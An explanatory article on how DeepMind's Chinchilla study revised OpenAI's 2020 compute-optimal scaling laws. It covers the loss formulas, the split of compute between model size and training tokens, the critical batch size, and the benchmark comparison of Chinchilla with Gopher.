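# How DeepMind's Chinchilla study corrected OpenAI's compute-optimal scaling laws

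## The choice between a larger model and more training text

A neural scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts how well a neural network will perform from its size, the amount of training data, or the amount of computation used in training. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, use these formulas to plan training runs that cost too much to repeat. Part of the planning is deciding how to split a fixed amount of computation between making the model larger and training it on more text.

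Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI concluded in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (January 2020) that most of any extra computation should go into a larger model, with training text growing only slowly. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind concluded in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (March 2022) that model size and training text should grow in equal proportion. They supported this with Chinchilla, a model that beat DeepMind's Gopher using the same amount of computation, though it was a quarter of Gopher's size.

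### Parameters, tokens, loss and compute

A language model predicts the next token in a text. A token can be a whole word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *AI Technology Stack Glossary* (2026) gives the example of "unbelievable" broken into "un", "believe" and "able". A model's size, N, is its number of parameters, which are the numbers that training adjusts. Gopher has 280 billion parameters and Chinchilla has 70 billion. D is the number of tokens that a model processes in training.

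Loss measures how badly the model predicts text. At each point in a text, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over many tokens. A loss of 2.3 corresponds to giving the right token a probability of about one in ten. No model can reach a loss of zero, because text is partly unpredictable. Loss is also only a stand-in for usefulness, and Kaplan and colleagues left open how much a lower loss would improve performance on particular language tasks.

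Training compute, C, is the number of arithmetic operations that the whole training run takes, in FLOP (floating-point operations, each a single addition or multiplication). For the transformer, the network design behind nearly all large language models, there is a simple estimate:

C ≈ 6ND

The six is the approximate number of operations that training takes per parameter for each token. To process a token, the model multiplies each parameter by another number and adds the result to a running sum, which takes two operations. Training then works backwards through the model to find out how each parameter should change, which takes about twice as many operations, or four more.

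The estimate leaves out some of the work of relating a token to the tokens before it, which Kaplan and colleagues judged small for the models they studied. Hoffmann and colleagues checked the estimate against a fuller count for six models of 73 million to 6.8 billion parameters, and the two never differed by more than about 10 percent. When counting N, OpenAI left out the embedding parameters, which store a vector for each vocabulary item, while DeepMind included them. This difference hardly matters for a large model, but embeddings make up a large share of a small model's parameters.

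A developer usually knows C before training starts, from the number of chips and weeks available. With C fixed, the choice of N also sets the token count, D = C/(6N), so doubling the model's size halves the training text. The compute-optimal split is the one that gives the lowest loss for a given C.

### One budget, three models

Suppose a developer has 10^21 FLOP to spend, a little under a five-hundredth of what DeepMind spent on Gopher, and is considering models of 1, 3 and 10 billion parameters. The formula fixes how much text each can have. To predict the loss one needs a further formula, and the form that DeepMind's team used is convenient here:

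L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have. The second term is the loss added by the model's limited size, and the third is the loss added by the limited training text. The table uses the constants from *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024), which refitted the formula to data read off one of DeepMind's charts (E = 1.817, A = 482, α = 0.348, B = 2,085, β = 0.366).

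| Parameters | Tokens | Tokens per parameter | Penalty for limited size | Penalty for limited text | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 167 billion | 167 | 0.357 | 0.164 | 2.338 |
| 3 billion | 56 billion | 19 | 0.244 | 0.245 | 2.306 |
| 10 billion | 17 billion | 1.7 | 0.160 | 0.380 | 2.358 |

The small model has plenty of text but too little capacity to make use of it. By the time it has processed 100 billion tokens, each further billion improves it very little, and the compute would have done more good in a larger model. The 10-billion-parameter model has the opposite trouble. It could in principle predict much better than the other two, but every token costs ten times as much to process as in the smallest model, and the budget runs out while the loss is still falling fast. (Its ratio of 1.7 tokens per parameter is also that of GPT-3, the 175-billion-parameter model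 that OpenAI released in 2020.)

The best model size is where the two effects balance. Substituting C/(6N) for D and setting the derivative of the loss to zero gives αA/N^α = βB/D^β. At this point, making the model one percent larger lowers the first penalty by as much as the resulting cut in training text raises the second. With the constants above, the best split of 10^21 FLOP is about 2.8 billion parameters and 60 billion tokens.

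The small differences in the last column correspond to large differences in compute. By the same formula, the 1-billion-parameter model would need about 80 percent more compute to match the loss of the 3-billion one, and the 10-billion-parameter model would need about 50 percent more. Smaller errors in model size matter less. Kaplan and colleagues calculated from their own fits that a model between 0.6 and 2.2 times the best size can reach the same loss with at most 20 percent more compute. A developer who misjudges the best size by a factor of one and a half therefore wastes little compute.

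The 10-billion-parameter model in the table is undertrained, meaning that a smaller model trained on more text would have reached a lower loss with the same compute. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, also uses the word for models too large for their token budget. The term is relative only to training compute, so a model can be undertrained even after training on a huge amount of text. DeepMind estimated that the compute-optimal token count for a trillion-parameter model is about 21 trillion, so such a model would still be undertrained after 10 trillion tokens. The term also does not mean that training stopped before the loss levelled off, since OpenAI and DeepMind both found that compute-optimal training stops well before that point.

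An undertrained model may even have been a sensible choice, because the definition of "undertrained" ignores how much text was available, how much time the developer had and how much the finished model costs to run. Smaller models are cheaper to run, however, so running costs are usually a reason to train a smaller model on more text. Many developers now deliberately overtrain, giving a model more text than is compute-optimal for its size.

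### What an exponent of 0.73 or 0.5 means

The example used a fixed budget, but OpenAI and DeepMind disagreed about how much to increase model size and training text as the budget grows. Both groups expressed their answers as power laws.

In a power law, one quantity varies as another raised to a fixed exponent, as in y = k·x^p. Multiplying x by a given factor always multiplies y by a fixed factor, whatever the starting value of x. On a chart with logarithmic axes, a power law is a straight line with slope p. Kaplan and colleagues found, for instance, that when neither text nor compute is the limit, loss falls as N^−0.076, where N is the number of parameters. Each doubling of the parameters therefore multiplies the loss by about 0.95.

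The two studies disagreed about how best to split additional compute between model size and training text. If the best model size N grows as C^a and the best token count D grows as C^b, where C is compute, then a and b must add up to 1, because N times D is proportional to C. OpenAI estimated a at 0.73 and b at 0.27, while DeepMind estimated both at close to 0.5.

For a tenfold rise in compute, OpenAI's exponent of 0.73 means 10^0.73, or 5.4, times as many parameters and 1.9 times as many tokens. (Kaplan and colleagues rounded these to five and two, while Hoffmann and colleagues quoted them as 5.5 and 1.8.) DeepMind's exponent of 0.5 means 3.2 times as many of each. The gap widens as compute grows. For a thousandfold rise, OpenAI's rule gives a model 155 times larger trained on 6.5 times as much text, while DeepMind's gives about 32 times as much of both.

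Under OpenAI's rule, the number of tokens per parameter therefore falls to about a third with every tenfold rise in compute, so the largest models get the least text for their size. Under DeepMind's rule, it stays at about 20. The loss formula above could explain this constant ratio. Solving the balance condition for N gives a = β/(α + β), which is one half, and so keeps the ratio constant, whenever the two penalties shrink at the same rate. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) points out that the algebra does not require α and β to be nearly equal, and that this is an empirical finding.

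### Why developers extrapolate

Hoffmann and colleagues note that it is typically feasible to train a large model only once, so developers usually can't train a dozen full-size models and keep the best. Instead, they train many small models, find the best size at each of several small budgets, draw a line through those points and read off the size for the large run. The exponents matter in practice mainly because developers choose the size this way.

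The small runs are a substantial expense. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, an analysis for the research institute Epoch AI, Denain and Wu (2026) estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, of which only about $500 million went into the final runs behind released models. The rest included spending on experiments at various scales, synthetic data generation and unreleased models. For two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, they estimate that final runs took 23 and 12 percent of research compute spending, respectively. These figures are recent, and the proportions in 2020 may have been different.

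A small error in a scaling law can become a large one when the law is extrapolated to bigger compute budgets. At 10^21 FLOP, the budget in the example, DeepMind's team calculated that OpenAI's law gave a best size of 4.68 billion parameters, while one of their own methods gave 2.86 billion. They trained a model close to each size, and the smaller one did better. The two estimates differ by a factor of 1.6, and by the OpenAI group's own estimate, a model that far from the best size would need less than 20 percent more compute to perform as well. Extrapolating each estimate to a budget a thousand times larger, using its own exponent, gives roughly 725 billion and 90 billion parameters, which differ by a factor of eight. At that scale, nobody is likely to train both models to compare them.

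Small runs are also hard to measure reliably. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, fitted scaling laws to models of 4 to 34 million parameters. At each scale, they varied how many combinations of hyperparameters they tried, meaning the settings (such as the size of each training update) that a developer chooses before a run. With 4 or 16 combinations, they could not find a reliable law. With 64, the law was visible but imprecise, and it became accurate only with 256. They found that larger models are much less sensitive to these settings. A group that tunes its small models too little may therefore get the wrong slope from an experiment that looks sound, and even if it tunes them well, small errors will grow as it extends the line to larger models.

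### Two questions about the correction

Discussions of how to split training compute now usually start from DeepMind's result. The result alone is not enough evidence for either of the two broader lessons that people commonly draw from the episode.

One claim is that the 2020 law led developers to misallocate a great deal of compute. Lourie and colleagues state this as settled history, writing that OpenAI's paper called for parameters to grow much faster than data and that "as a result early language models were under-trained". Hoffmann and colleagues likewise linked the habit of building ever larger models to the 2020 paper. But experiments on how compute ought to be split cannot show why developers split it as they did. Establishing the claim would require showing that the models of those years really were too large for their compute, that developers chose the sizes because of OpenAI's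 law and would otherwise have chosen differently, and that the resulting loss was more than the few percent expected when a model's size is only slightly off.

The correction also suggests that knowledge of scaling did not depend on one company, since a laboratory other than OpenAI found the error and published a better rule. But DeepMind's team built on OpenAI's 2020 paper, describing their work as revisiting its question and assuming the same power-law relation between compute and model size. Correcting a published law is easier than thinking to look for one. How much easier depends on what researchers outside OpenAI had measured before January 2020 and what they later found without OpenAI's help.

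## OpenAI's 2020 experiments

### The models and the training runs

Kaplan and colleagues trained transformers ranging from 768 to 1.5 billion parameters, not counting embeddings, and recorded how each one's loss fell during training. They used WebText2, a collection of web pages linked on Reddit that had earned at least 3 "karma" (roughly, upvotes minus downvotes). It holds 20.3 million documents, or about 23 billion tokens, and the team kept 660 million of those tokens for testing.

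In each training step, the model processes a batch of text, and the training program then adjusts all the parameters once. Most of the runs lasted 250,000 steps and used batches of 512 sequences of 1,024 tokens, or about half a million tokens per batch. That comes to 131 billion tokens, so a typical run went through the corpus nearly six times. For the largest model, a run of this length takes about 1.2 × 10^21 FLOP, close to the budget in the earlier example.

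The learning rate sets how large each adjustment is. Unless noted otherwise, the team raised it over the first 3,000 steps (the warmup) and then lowered it along a cosine curve to zero at the end of the run. They tried other schedules on a 3-million-parameter model and concluded that the choice was mostly irrelevant, as long as the schedule had a warmup and a final decay and the sum of the rates over the run was large enough. They also found that lowering the rate all the way to zero tended to improve the loss by a fixed amount near the end.

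To estimate how well a model would do with fewer tokens, OpenAI's team mostly read its loss partway through a long run. At that point the learning rate was still high, whereas a run planned to stop there would already have lowered it. Later researchers examined this mismatch as one possible reason OpenAI's exponent was too high.

The team also varied the shape of the models. A network with 6 very wide layers came within 3 percent of the loss of a 48-layer network of similar size, so they could describe a model by its parameter count alone. This worked better when they left the embeddings out of the count, which put nearly all the models on a single line. With embeddings included, models of different depths followed different trends.

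### The fitted laws

Three of the paper's formulas matter most for the allocation question:

L(N) = (8.8 × 10^13 / N)^0.076

L(D) = (5.4 × 10^13 / D)^0.095

L(N, S) = (6.5 × 10^13 / N)^0.077 + (2,100 / S)^0.76

The first gives the loss of a model trained on plenty of text nearly to convergence, the point where further training stops helping. It predicts a loss of about 2.38 for a model with a billion parameters.

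The second law applies when the amount of training text limits performance. The team trained a 36-layer model on subsets of the corpus and ended each run when the loss on the test text stopped falling. Here D is the number of distinct tokens available, which the model could see more than once. Doubling D multiplies the loss by about 0.94.

The third describes a model during training, after S steps. Its first term is the loss that the model is heading towards, and its second is the distance it still has to go. (S is the number of steps after a correction for batch size, explained below.)

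None of the three formulas has a minimum loss term like the E in DeepMind's, so taken literally, they predict that loss can fall to zero. Kaplan and colleagues knew that it could not, but they saw no sign of loss levelling off in the range they tested.

The second term of L(N, S) does not contain N, so a model of 10 million parameters and one of a billion approach their own final losses at the same rate per step. Because the larger model has a lower final loss, its loss is lower after any given number of steps, and it needs less text to reach any particular loss. The team found that the amount of text needed to reach a fixed loss fell by a factor of almost 100 between their smallest models and a very large one.

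### The critical batch size

A model can process the same number of tokens in many small batches or a few large ones, and the choice affects how much it learns from them. The team corrected for this using their earlier paper, *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training* (McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei, 2018), which examined how large a batch can get before the extra text in it is wasted.

In each step, the training program uses the batch to estimate the gradient, which is how the loss would change if each parameter were nudged. With a small batch, the estimate is mostly noise, so doubling the batch makes each step about twice as useful. Training then takes about half as many steps and no more total compute. With a very large batch, the estimate is already close to exact, so doubling the batch doubles the compute per step for almost no benefit.

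McCandlish and colleagues placed the turning point roughly where the noise is as large as the signal, that is, at a batch size equal to the variance of the gradient across examples divided by its squared length. They checked this on eight tasks, including image classification, language modelling and the video game Dota 2, and it predicted the largest useful batch to within about an order of magnitude. They also found a simple relation between the steps S and the examples E (tokens, for a language model) that it takes to reach a given loss:

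(S/S_min − 1)(E/E_min − 1) = 1

S_min is the fewest training steps needed to reach a given loss, which requires very large batches, and E_min is the fewest training examples needed, which requires very small ones. The critical batch size is E_min/S_min, and training at that size takes 2S_min steps and 2E_min examples.

It grows as training goes on. OpenAI's *How AI training scales* (2018), a plain-language account of the same work, suggests this is because a network first learns features that appear in almost every example, such as the edges in images, and needs only a few examples to learn them. Later it learns rarer features, so the examples in a large batch are less redundant.

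For language models, Kaplan and colleagues found that the critical batch size depended on the loss and not directly on the size of the model. Their fit gives about 270,000 tokens at a loss of 4 and 1.1 million at a loss of 3. Their standard batch of 524,288 tokens was therefore too large early in training, which wasted compute, and too small later, which required extra steps. They adjusted every run to estimate the least compute that could have reached the same loss. The adjustment reduced small compute budgets more than large ones and changed the exponent relating loss to compute from 0.057 to 0.050.

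Later work supports part of this. In *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?* (2024), Zhang, Morwani and colleagues trained models of 85 million to 1.2 billion parameters. They agreed that model size itself matters little, but found that the critical batch size depends on the amount of training data, D. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) sets its batch sizes by their rule, in which the critical batch size grows as about D^0.47. OpenAI's exponents imply growth closer to D^0.9. With the newer exponent, a developer who trains on much more text would also need many more steps.

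### From learning curves to an allocation rule

The team used the corrected figures to find the model with the lowest loss at each level of compute. On logarithmic axes, the sizes of these models lay close to a straight line with a slope of 0.73, so the best model size N grows with compute C as C^0.73.

In two other fits, loss (L) falls as C^−0.05 and the critical batch size scales as L^−4.8, so the batch size grows as C^0.24. Training compute is C = 6 × N × B × S, where N is the number of parameters, B is the batch size and S is the number of steps. Since N grows as C^0.73, S grows as C^0.03 (1 − 0.73 − 0.24). The number of tokens is B × S, so it grows as C^0.27.

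For a thousandfold increase in compute, the batch size grows about fivefold and the number of training steps rises by only 23 percent. The team thought the number of steps might not need to increase at all, since its exponent of 0.03 was hard to distinguish from zero. A developer with enough chips could then train a much larger model in barely more steps than a small one.

They also derived the rule from L(N, S). Substituting C/(6NB) for S and setting the derivative to zero shows that training should stop when the second term is about a tenth of the first (0.076/0.76), which puts the loss about 10 percent above what the model would eventually reach. They compared this with training to within 2 percent of that final loss, which they guessed was normal practice. To reach the same loss, the efficient run would use a model 2.7 times larger, 7.7 times fewer steps and 65 percent less compute.

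The same condition is why the rule favours size so heavily. If the model grows tenfold, its final loss falls by about 16 percent, and the second term must shrink by the same proportion to remain a tenth of the first. Because that term falls steeply as S increases, this takes only 26 percent more steps. The rest of the increase in tokens comes from larger batches.

The derivation predicted an exponent of 0.71, which OpenAI's researchers considered a good match for the measured 0.73. The constants printed in the paper give 0.68, and the main text uses 0.054 for an intermediate exponent that the appendix gives as 0.052. The match is weaker evidence than it looks because both numbers come from the same learning curves. It shows that the formula describes those curves well, but if the curves misrepresented shorter runs, both estimates would be wrong.

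Kaplan's team and DeepMind disagreed mostly about how fast the best model size grows with compute. Kaplan's team measured compute in petaFLOP-days. One petaFLOP-day is 10^15 operations per second for a day, or 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP. At that budget, their fits give a model of 1.3 billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens, which is 15 tokens per parameter and close to Chinchilla's 20. A developer working near the scale of the experiments would therefore have gone only slightly wrong by following the rule. At a thousand petaFLOP-days, the fits give about 200 billion parameters and 130 billion tokens, or 0.6 tokens per parameter.

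In their discussion, Kaplan and colleagues wrote, "Big models may be more important than big data." This followed from their finding that larger models need less text to reach the same loss. They then called for better ways to split a model across many chips. Their fits also gave developers who wanted to train quickly a reason to use larger models. They predicted that a model 2.2 times the optimal size would reach the same loss in 45 percent fewer steps, using 20 percent more compute. They also noted that researchers at Baidu had found the opposite relation in 2017, with data growing faster than model size.

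### Where the laws contradict each other

The paper shows that its own laws cannot all hold at larger scales. L(D) is the lowest loss that any model can reach with a given amount of text, however much compute it uses. The allocation rule increases the amount of text very slowly as compute grows, so with enough compute the predicted loss falls below L(D).

The table works this out from the paper's fitted constants, assuming that the model sees each token once.

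| Compute (petaFLOP-days) | Tokens under the rule | Loss predicted from compute | Lowest loss possible with that text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 69 billion | 2.11 | 1.88 |
| 10,000 | 240 billion | 1.68 | 1.67 |
| 100,000 | 450 billion | 1.49 | 1.58 |

The two predictions meet at about 10^4 petaFLOP-days of compute, a trillion parameters and a trillion tokens of text. "Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" warns that all of these values could be off by a factor of ten in either direction. The largest standard training run in the study used about 14 petaFLOP-days, so the meeting point was far beyond anything the study had tested.

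A related conflict appears in their results on overfitting, which is when a model fits its training text so closely that it does worse on new text. They found that to avoid this in models trained close to convergence, the amount of text should grow as N^0.74. Under their allocation rule, that works out to C^0.54, twice the exponent the rule itself gives for text. This happens to be close to what DeepMind later found for compute-optimal training, but it describes how much distinct text a model needs to avoid overfitting, not how best to spend compute.

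Kaplan and colleagues concluded that their laws must break down at or before the crossing. They conjectured that a model of that size might have extracted all the reliable information in text, in which case the loss at the crossing, about 1.7, would be a rough estimate of how unpredictable language is. They noted that the position of the crossing was very sensitive to the exponents, but did not suggest that the allocation exponent might be wrong.

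### The caveats

An appendix lists the researchers' doubts. They had no theory for any of the laws, so they could not tell where to trust them. They were not especially confident in their predictions of the critical batch size far outside the range they had measured. Their fits were poor for the smallest datasets, and they had not experimented with techniques that reduce overfitting. Their compute estimate left out computation that becomes significant when a model processes very long passages. They might also have failed to tune some setting that affects scaling.

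The best learning rate depends on a run's target loss, and a higher rate may work for a short run. The team had not tried higher rates for runs that stopped before convergence, even though their main recommendation for allocating compute was to stop well before convergence. The abstract does not mention this limitation.

### Images, video and mathematics

In October 2020 OpenAI published a follow-up, *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, that seemed to confirm the rule. Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020) trained transformers on images, video, captioned images and mathematics problems. In every domain the best model size grew as a power of compute. The exponent was 0.71 for video, 0.69 for mathematics, 0.64 to 0.75 for images, and about 0.7 for captioned images. For language, they reused the exponent of 0.73 from January.

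OpenAI's researchers had not expected such different kinds of data to agree, and they concluded that their findings for language applied generally. They estimated that data should grow with model size N as about N^0.4, and said that it should grow no faster than N^(2/3). DeepMind later found that data for language models should grow in proportion to N, which is well above that limit.

However, the agreement is not independent evidence for the rule. McCandlish and Kaplan led both studies. The second study again used one type of learning-rate schedule, with a 3,000-step warmup and runs of at least 250,000 steps, and again read the best model size off the learning curves. If that method raised the exponent for text, it could have done the same for images. The second study also omitted the first study's correction for critical batch size, which would have required new measurements in each domain.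 The exponents for the same set of images at three resolutions were 0.64, 0.75 and 0.65, which suggests how uncertain each one is.

Henighan and colleagues found the contradiction again with low-resolution images. Their new hypothesis was that a small model learns only part of what it can from a piece of data on the first pass and needs more passes to learn the rest. Larger models would learn more from the first pass, until they learned nearly everything in one pass and could improve further only with more data. The researchers wrote that the best balance between model size and data might therefore eventually change.

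The blog post *the scaling inconsistency*, an outside reader's response to the follow-up, compares this to a quarry, where better machinery extracts the stone faster but getting more stone than the quarry holds requires a bigger quarry. Drawing on OpenAI's own papers, the post placed the change a little beyond GPT-3 and predicted that developers would then put less of each additional unit of compute into model size and more into data. But it accepted the 2020 rule for models up to about GPT-3's size, whereas DeepMind's experiments implied that the rule was already wrong for much smaller models.

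### What has lasted

Researchers still rely on the finding that loss falls smoothly and predictably with scale. *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs* (2025) reports that error typically falls as a power law in model size, data and compute, citing the January 2020 paper among others. *Scaling Beyond Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) trained standard language models as a baseline and found that both the lowest loss and the best model size followed approximate power laws in compute. Forecasting large models from small ones has also spread beyond text, with *Visual Autoregressive Modeling* (2024) applying OpenAI's protocol to an image generator. Henighan and colleagues at OpenAI amended the formulas for most kinds of data by adding a constant, so that the predicted loss levels off above zero.

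Researchers have since revised the allocation rule, but slides from a fall 2024 course, published by MIT OpenCourseWare, still give the exponents 0.73 and 0.27, along with a warning to take the exact numbers "with a grain of salt".

The loss forecasts could be accurate even if the allocation was wrong, because a model of moderately wrong size needs only about 20 percent more compute to reach the same loss. With a scaling exponent of 0.05, that much compute changes the loss by less than 1 percent, which is hard to see on a chart that spans eight orders of magnitude.

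## DeepMind's 2022 experiments

OpenAI's team had taken most of its evidence from training runs of a single planned length. At DeepMind, Hoffmann and colleagues varied both model size and training length, and they matched each run's learning rate schedule to the number of tokens it would train on. They trained over 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. Most of these models had more than 500 million parameters, while many of OpenAI's had fewer than 100 million.

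### Planning each run's length

DeepMind trained the models on MassiveText, the collection it had also used for Gopher. Web pages from DeepMind's own crawl made up 45 percent of the training mix and books 30 percent. The rest was news, computer code, Wikipedia and C4, a public collection of filtered web pages. No run in the scaling study was long enough to go through the whole collection once, while most of OpenAI's runs had trained on the same text more than once.

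DeepMind's team lowered the learning rate along a cosine curve, as OpenAI had, but only to a tenth of its peak. They found little difference between this and lowering it to zero, though stopping at a fifth of the peak was clearly worse. They also tested curves from 1 to 5 times as long as the training run. Curves up to 25 percent longer than the run did little harm. Beyond that, the final loss was noticeably higher, because training ended before the learning rate had fallen far enough.

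OpenAI's loss readings from partway through long runs had been too high in the same way, and Hoffmann and colleagues gave this as one reason OpenAI had undervalued training text. The finding also means a developer has to decide how long a run will be before starting it.

Runs of this kind are fairly repeatable. When the team trained five 1.1-billion-parameter models on different random subsets of the data, the losses averaged 2.488 with a standard deviation of 0.0026.

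### The envelope of the training curves

The team analysed the runs in three ways, each giving a separate estimate of how the best model size and token count grow with compute. One analysis used the complete training curves of models with 70 million to 10 billion parameters. The team trained each size four times, with the longest run 16 times the length of the shortest. They then smoothed the curves and interpolated between measurements to get each run's loss at every level of compute it had passed through.

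They then took 1,500 levels of compute, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale. At each level they noted which run had the lowest loss, how large its model was and how many tokens it had processed. These points form the lower envelope of all the curves. On logarithmic axes, the lines fitted to parameters and tokens against compute both had a slope of 0.50. Hoffmann and colleagues extended the lines to 5.76 × 10^23 FLOP, their figure for Gopher's training compute, and found that the best model for that compute would have 67 billion parameters and train on 1.5 trillion tokens.

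Like OpenAI, DeepMind took points from unfinished runs, but the objection applies less here because DeepMind trained each model size for four different lengths, so a run near its end was usually available for comparison. Every point on the envelope came from the last 15 percent of its run. By then the cosine curve has cut the learning rate to about 15 percent of its peak or less, whereas halfway through the run it is still above 50 percent.

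### Curves of equal compute

An IsoFLOP curve shows the losses of models of different sizes trained with the same compute. Hoffmann and colleagues drew nine of these curves, for compute budgets from 6 × 10^18 to 3 × 10^21 FLOP. At each budget they trained models with up to 16 billion parameters, each on as many tokens as the budget allowed. At 10^20 FLOP, for example, a model with 500 million parameters gets 33 billion tokens and one with 2 billion parameters gets 8 billion.

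For each compute budget, the team plotted final loss against model size and got a U-shaped curve, with models too small for their text on one side and undertrained models on the other. They fitted a parabola to each curve and took its lowest point as the best model size for that budget. The line through the nine best sizes had a slope of 0.49, and the corresponding line for tokens had a slope of 0.51. At Gopher's compute budget, the lines give 63 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens.

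This analysis uses far fewer points than the envelope, but each point is the final loss of a finished run. It also needs no formula for how loss depends on model size and the amount of training text, only a parabola that fits well near the lowest loss.

Gopher's compute is about 190 times the largest of the nine budgets, so a small error in the slope matters. To gauge that error, the team repeated the fit 100 times, each time on a random 80 percent of the data. The middle 80 percent of the resulting slopes ran from 0.462 to 0.534. At Gopher's compute, the two ends of this range give best model sizes that differ by a factor of about 1.5. OpenAI's exponent of 0.73 is far outside the range and would give a model 3.5 times as large as the slope of 0.49 does.

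The same check on the envelope gave a much narrower range, 0.488 to 0.502. That range is probably too narrow, because the 1,500 points come from far fewer runs and are not independent.

### A formula for the loss

The team also fitted the formula from the earlier example, L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β, to the final losses of all these runs. Hoffmann and colleagues derived its form by splitting the loss according to its causes. The penalty for limited text, B/D^β, is the gap in loss between the best possible transformer of a given size and one of the same size trained for a limited number of steps on a limited sample of text.

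Theory offered a rough idea of the exponents. For simple networks with two layers, the penalty for limited size should shrink as N^−0.5, and for training methods of this type the penalty for limited text should shrink no faster than D^−0.5. The fitted exponents were both smaller, so the penalties shrink more slowly than that:

L(N, D) = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

To find the five constants, the team minimised the Huber loss, a measure of error that gives outliers less weight than squared error does. They started the search from 4,500 combinations of values, in case it got stuck at a poor solution. When they gave outliers more weight, the formula followed the small runs too closely and predicted larger ones badly. (The search still stopped too early, an error that came to light only when Besiroglu and colleagues tried to replicate the fit in 2024.)

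The best split follows from the balance condition in the earlier example, αA/N^α = βB/D^β. Replacing D with C/(6N) and solving for N gives

N_opt = G × (C/6)^a, with a = β/(α + β) and G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α + β))

and the best token count is C/(6 × N_opt). With the constants above, a is 0.28/0.62, or 0.45, and G is 1.34. For Gopher, C/6 is 9.6 × 10^22, so the formula gives a best size of 32 billion parameters and 3.0 trillion tokens.

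The paper, however, reports an exponent of 0.46 and an optimal model size of 40 billion parameters. Rounding explains the difference. Besiroglu and colleagues found more precise exponents, α = 0.3392 and β = 0.2849, in comments in the paper's source file. These give 40 billion parameters and about 2.4 trillion tokens. The extra digits matter because D is so large. At 100 billion tokens, rounding 0.2849 to 0.28 raises the predicted penalty for limited text by about 13 percent.

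The table applies the formula, with the more precise exponents, to three ways of using roughly Gopher's compute.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Penalty for limited size | Penalty for limited text | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.053 | 0.221 | 1.967 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.085 | 0.142 | 1.921 |
| The formula's best split | 40 billion | 2.4 trillion | 0.103 | 0.122 | 1.918 |

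Most of Gopher's avoidable loss comes from training on too little text. Chinchilla's predicted loss is 0.046 lower than Gopher's. The constants that Besiroglu's team later fitted, which the earlier example used, reduce this gap to 0.026.

According to *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026), DeepMind never released the raw data behind the IsoFLOP curves, so researchers checking the results now use a set of 245 runs recovered from the published figures. The smallest token count in the set is 245 million, far below the 5 billion minimum stated in DeepMind's abstract.

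### Web pages, code and a test at 10^21 FLOP

Hoffmann and colleagues repeated the IsoFLOP analysis on C4 and on code from GitHub, with four compute budgets for each. The exponent for model size was 0.50 on C4 and 0.53 on code. They concluded that their result does not depend on the dataset, as long as training does not repeat any text.

Two datasets are few for such a general claim, and both were also part of MassiveText. The repeats used the same tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) and the same method of analysis as before, so they could not have revealed a fault in the method. They are still good evidence that the mix of text did not cause the disagreement with OpenAI, whose exponent of 0.73 is well above both new estimates.

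The earlier comparison at 10^21 FLOP tested the two laws directly against each other. The team trained a model of 4.74 billion parameters, close to the size that OpenAI's law called for, and one of 2.80 billion, close to the envelope's estimate. Both models had the same ratio of depth to width, the same peak learning rate, and batches of half a million tokens. The smaller model finished with the lower loss. That compute allows about 60 billion training tokens for the smaller model and about 35 billion for the larger one.

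DeepMind's formula predicts a gap of only about 0.015 here. That is still several times the variation the team measured between repeated runs of a 1.1-billion-parameter model, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Because the two models differed in little besides size and the amount of training text, this small test isolates the effect of the allocation better than the much larger comparison that made the paper famous.

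### Chinchilla against Gopher

The three analyses put the best model size for Gopher's compute budget at 40 to 70 billion parameters. DeepMind built Chinchilla at the upper end of that range, citing "dataset and computational efficiency", and trained it on 1.4 trillion tokens. A 40-billion-parameter model would have needed about a trillion more tokens.

Chinchilla has 80 layers, like Gopher, but each is half as wide. Most of a layer's parameters are in matrices whose height and width both scale with the layer's width, so halving that width leaves about a quarter of the parameters. Chinchilla therefore needs much less memory than Gopher and costs much less to run.

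The two models did use approximately the same compute. The 6ND estimate gives 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP for Chinchilla and 5.0 × 10^23 for Gopher, while DeepMind's more detailed count gives 6.3 × 10^23 for Gopher. If Chinchilla did use 17 percent more compute, the extra would have lowered its loss by about 0.005 according to DeepMind's formula, a small part of the predicted gap.

Hoffmann and colleagues compared the models on about 150 tasks. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on some of the main tests.

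| Test | Chinchilla | Gopher |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 67.6 | 60.0 |
| BIG-bench (average over 62 varied tasks) | 65.1 | 54.4 |
| RACE-h (reading comprehension) | 82.3 | 71.6 |
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 77.4 | 74.5 |
| TriviaQA (factual questions, five examples given) | 73.2 | 63.6 |
| Natural Questions (factual questions, five examples given) | 31.5 | 24.5 |
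| HellaSwag (common sense) | 80.8 | 79.2 |
| PIQA (common sense about physical objects) | 81.8 | 81.8 |

Chinchilla's largest gains over Gopher were on exams, factual questions and reading comprehension, while its gains on some of the common-sense tests were small. Chinchilla might know more facts because it was trained on almost five times as much text, but the experiment cannot confirm this. The paper describes Chinchilla as better than Gopher on all five common-sense benchmarks, but the two models' scores on PIQA are identical.

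In 2021, 73 forecasters predicted on average that the best model would score 63.4 percent on MMLU in June 2023. Chinchilla passed that figure more than a year early. GPT-3 had scored 43.9 percent.

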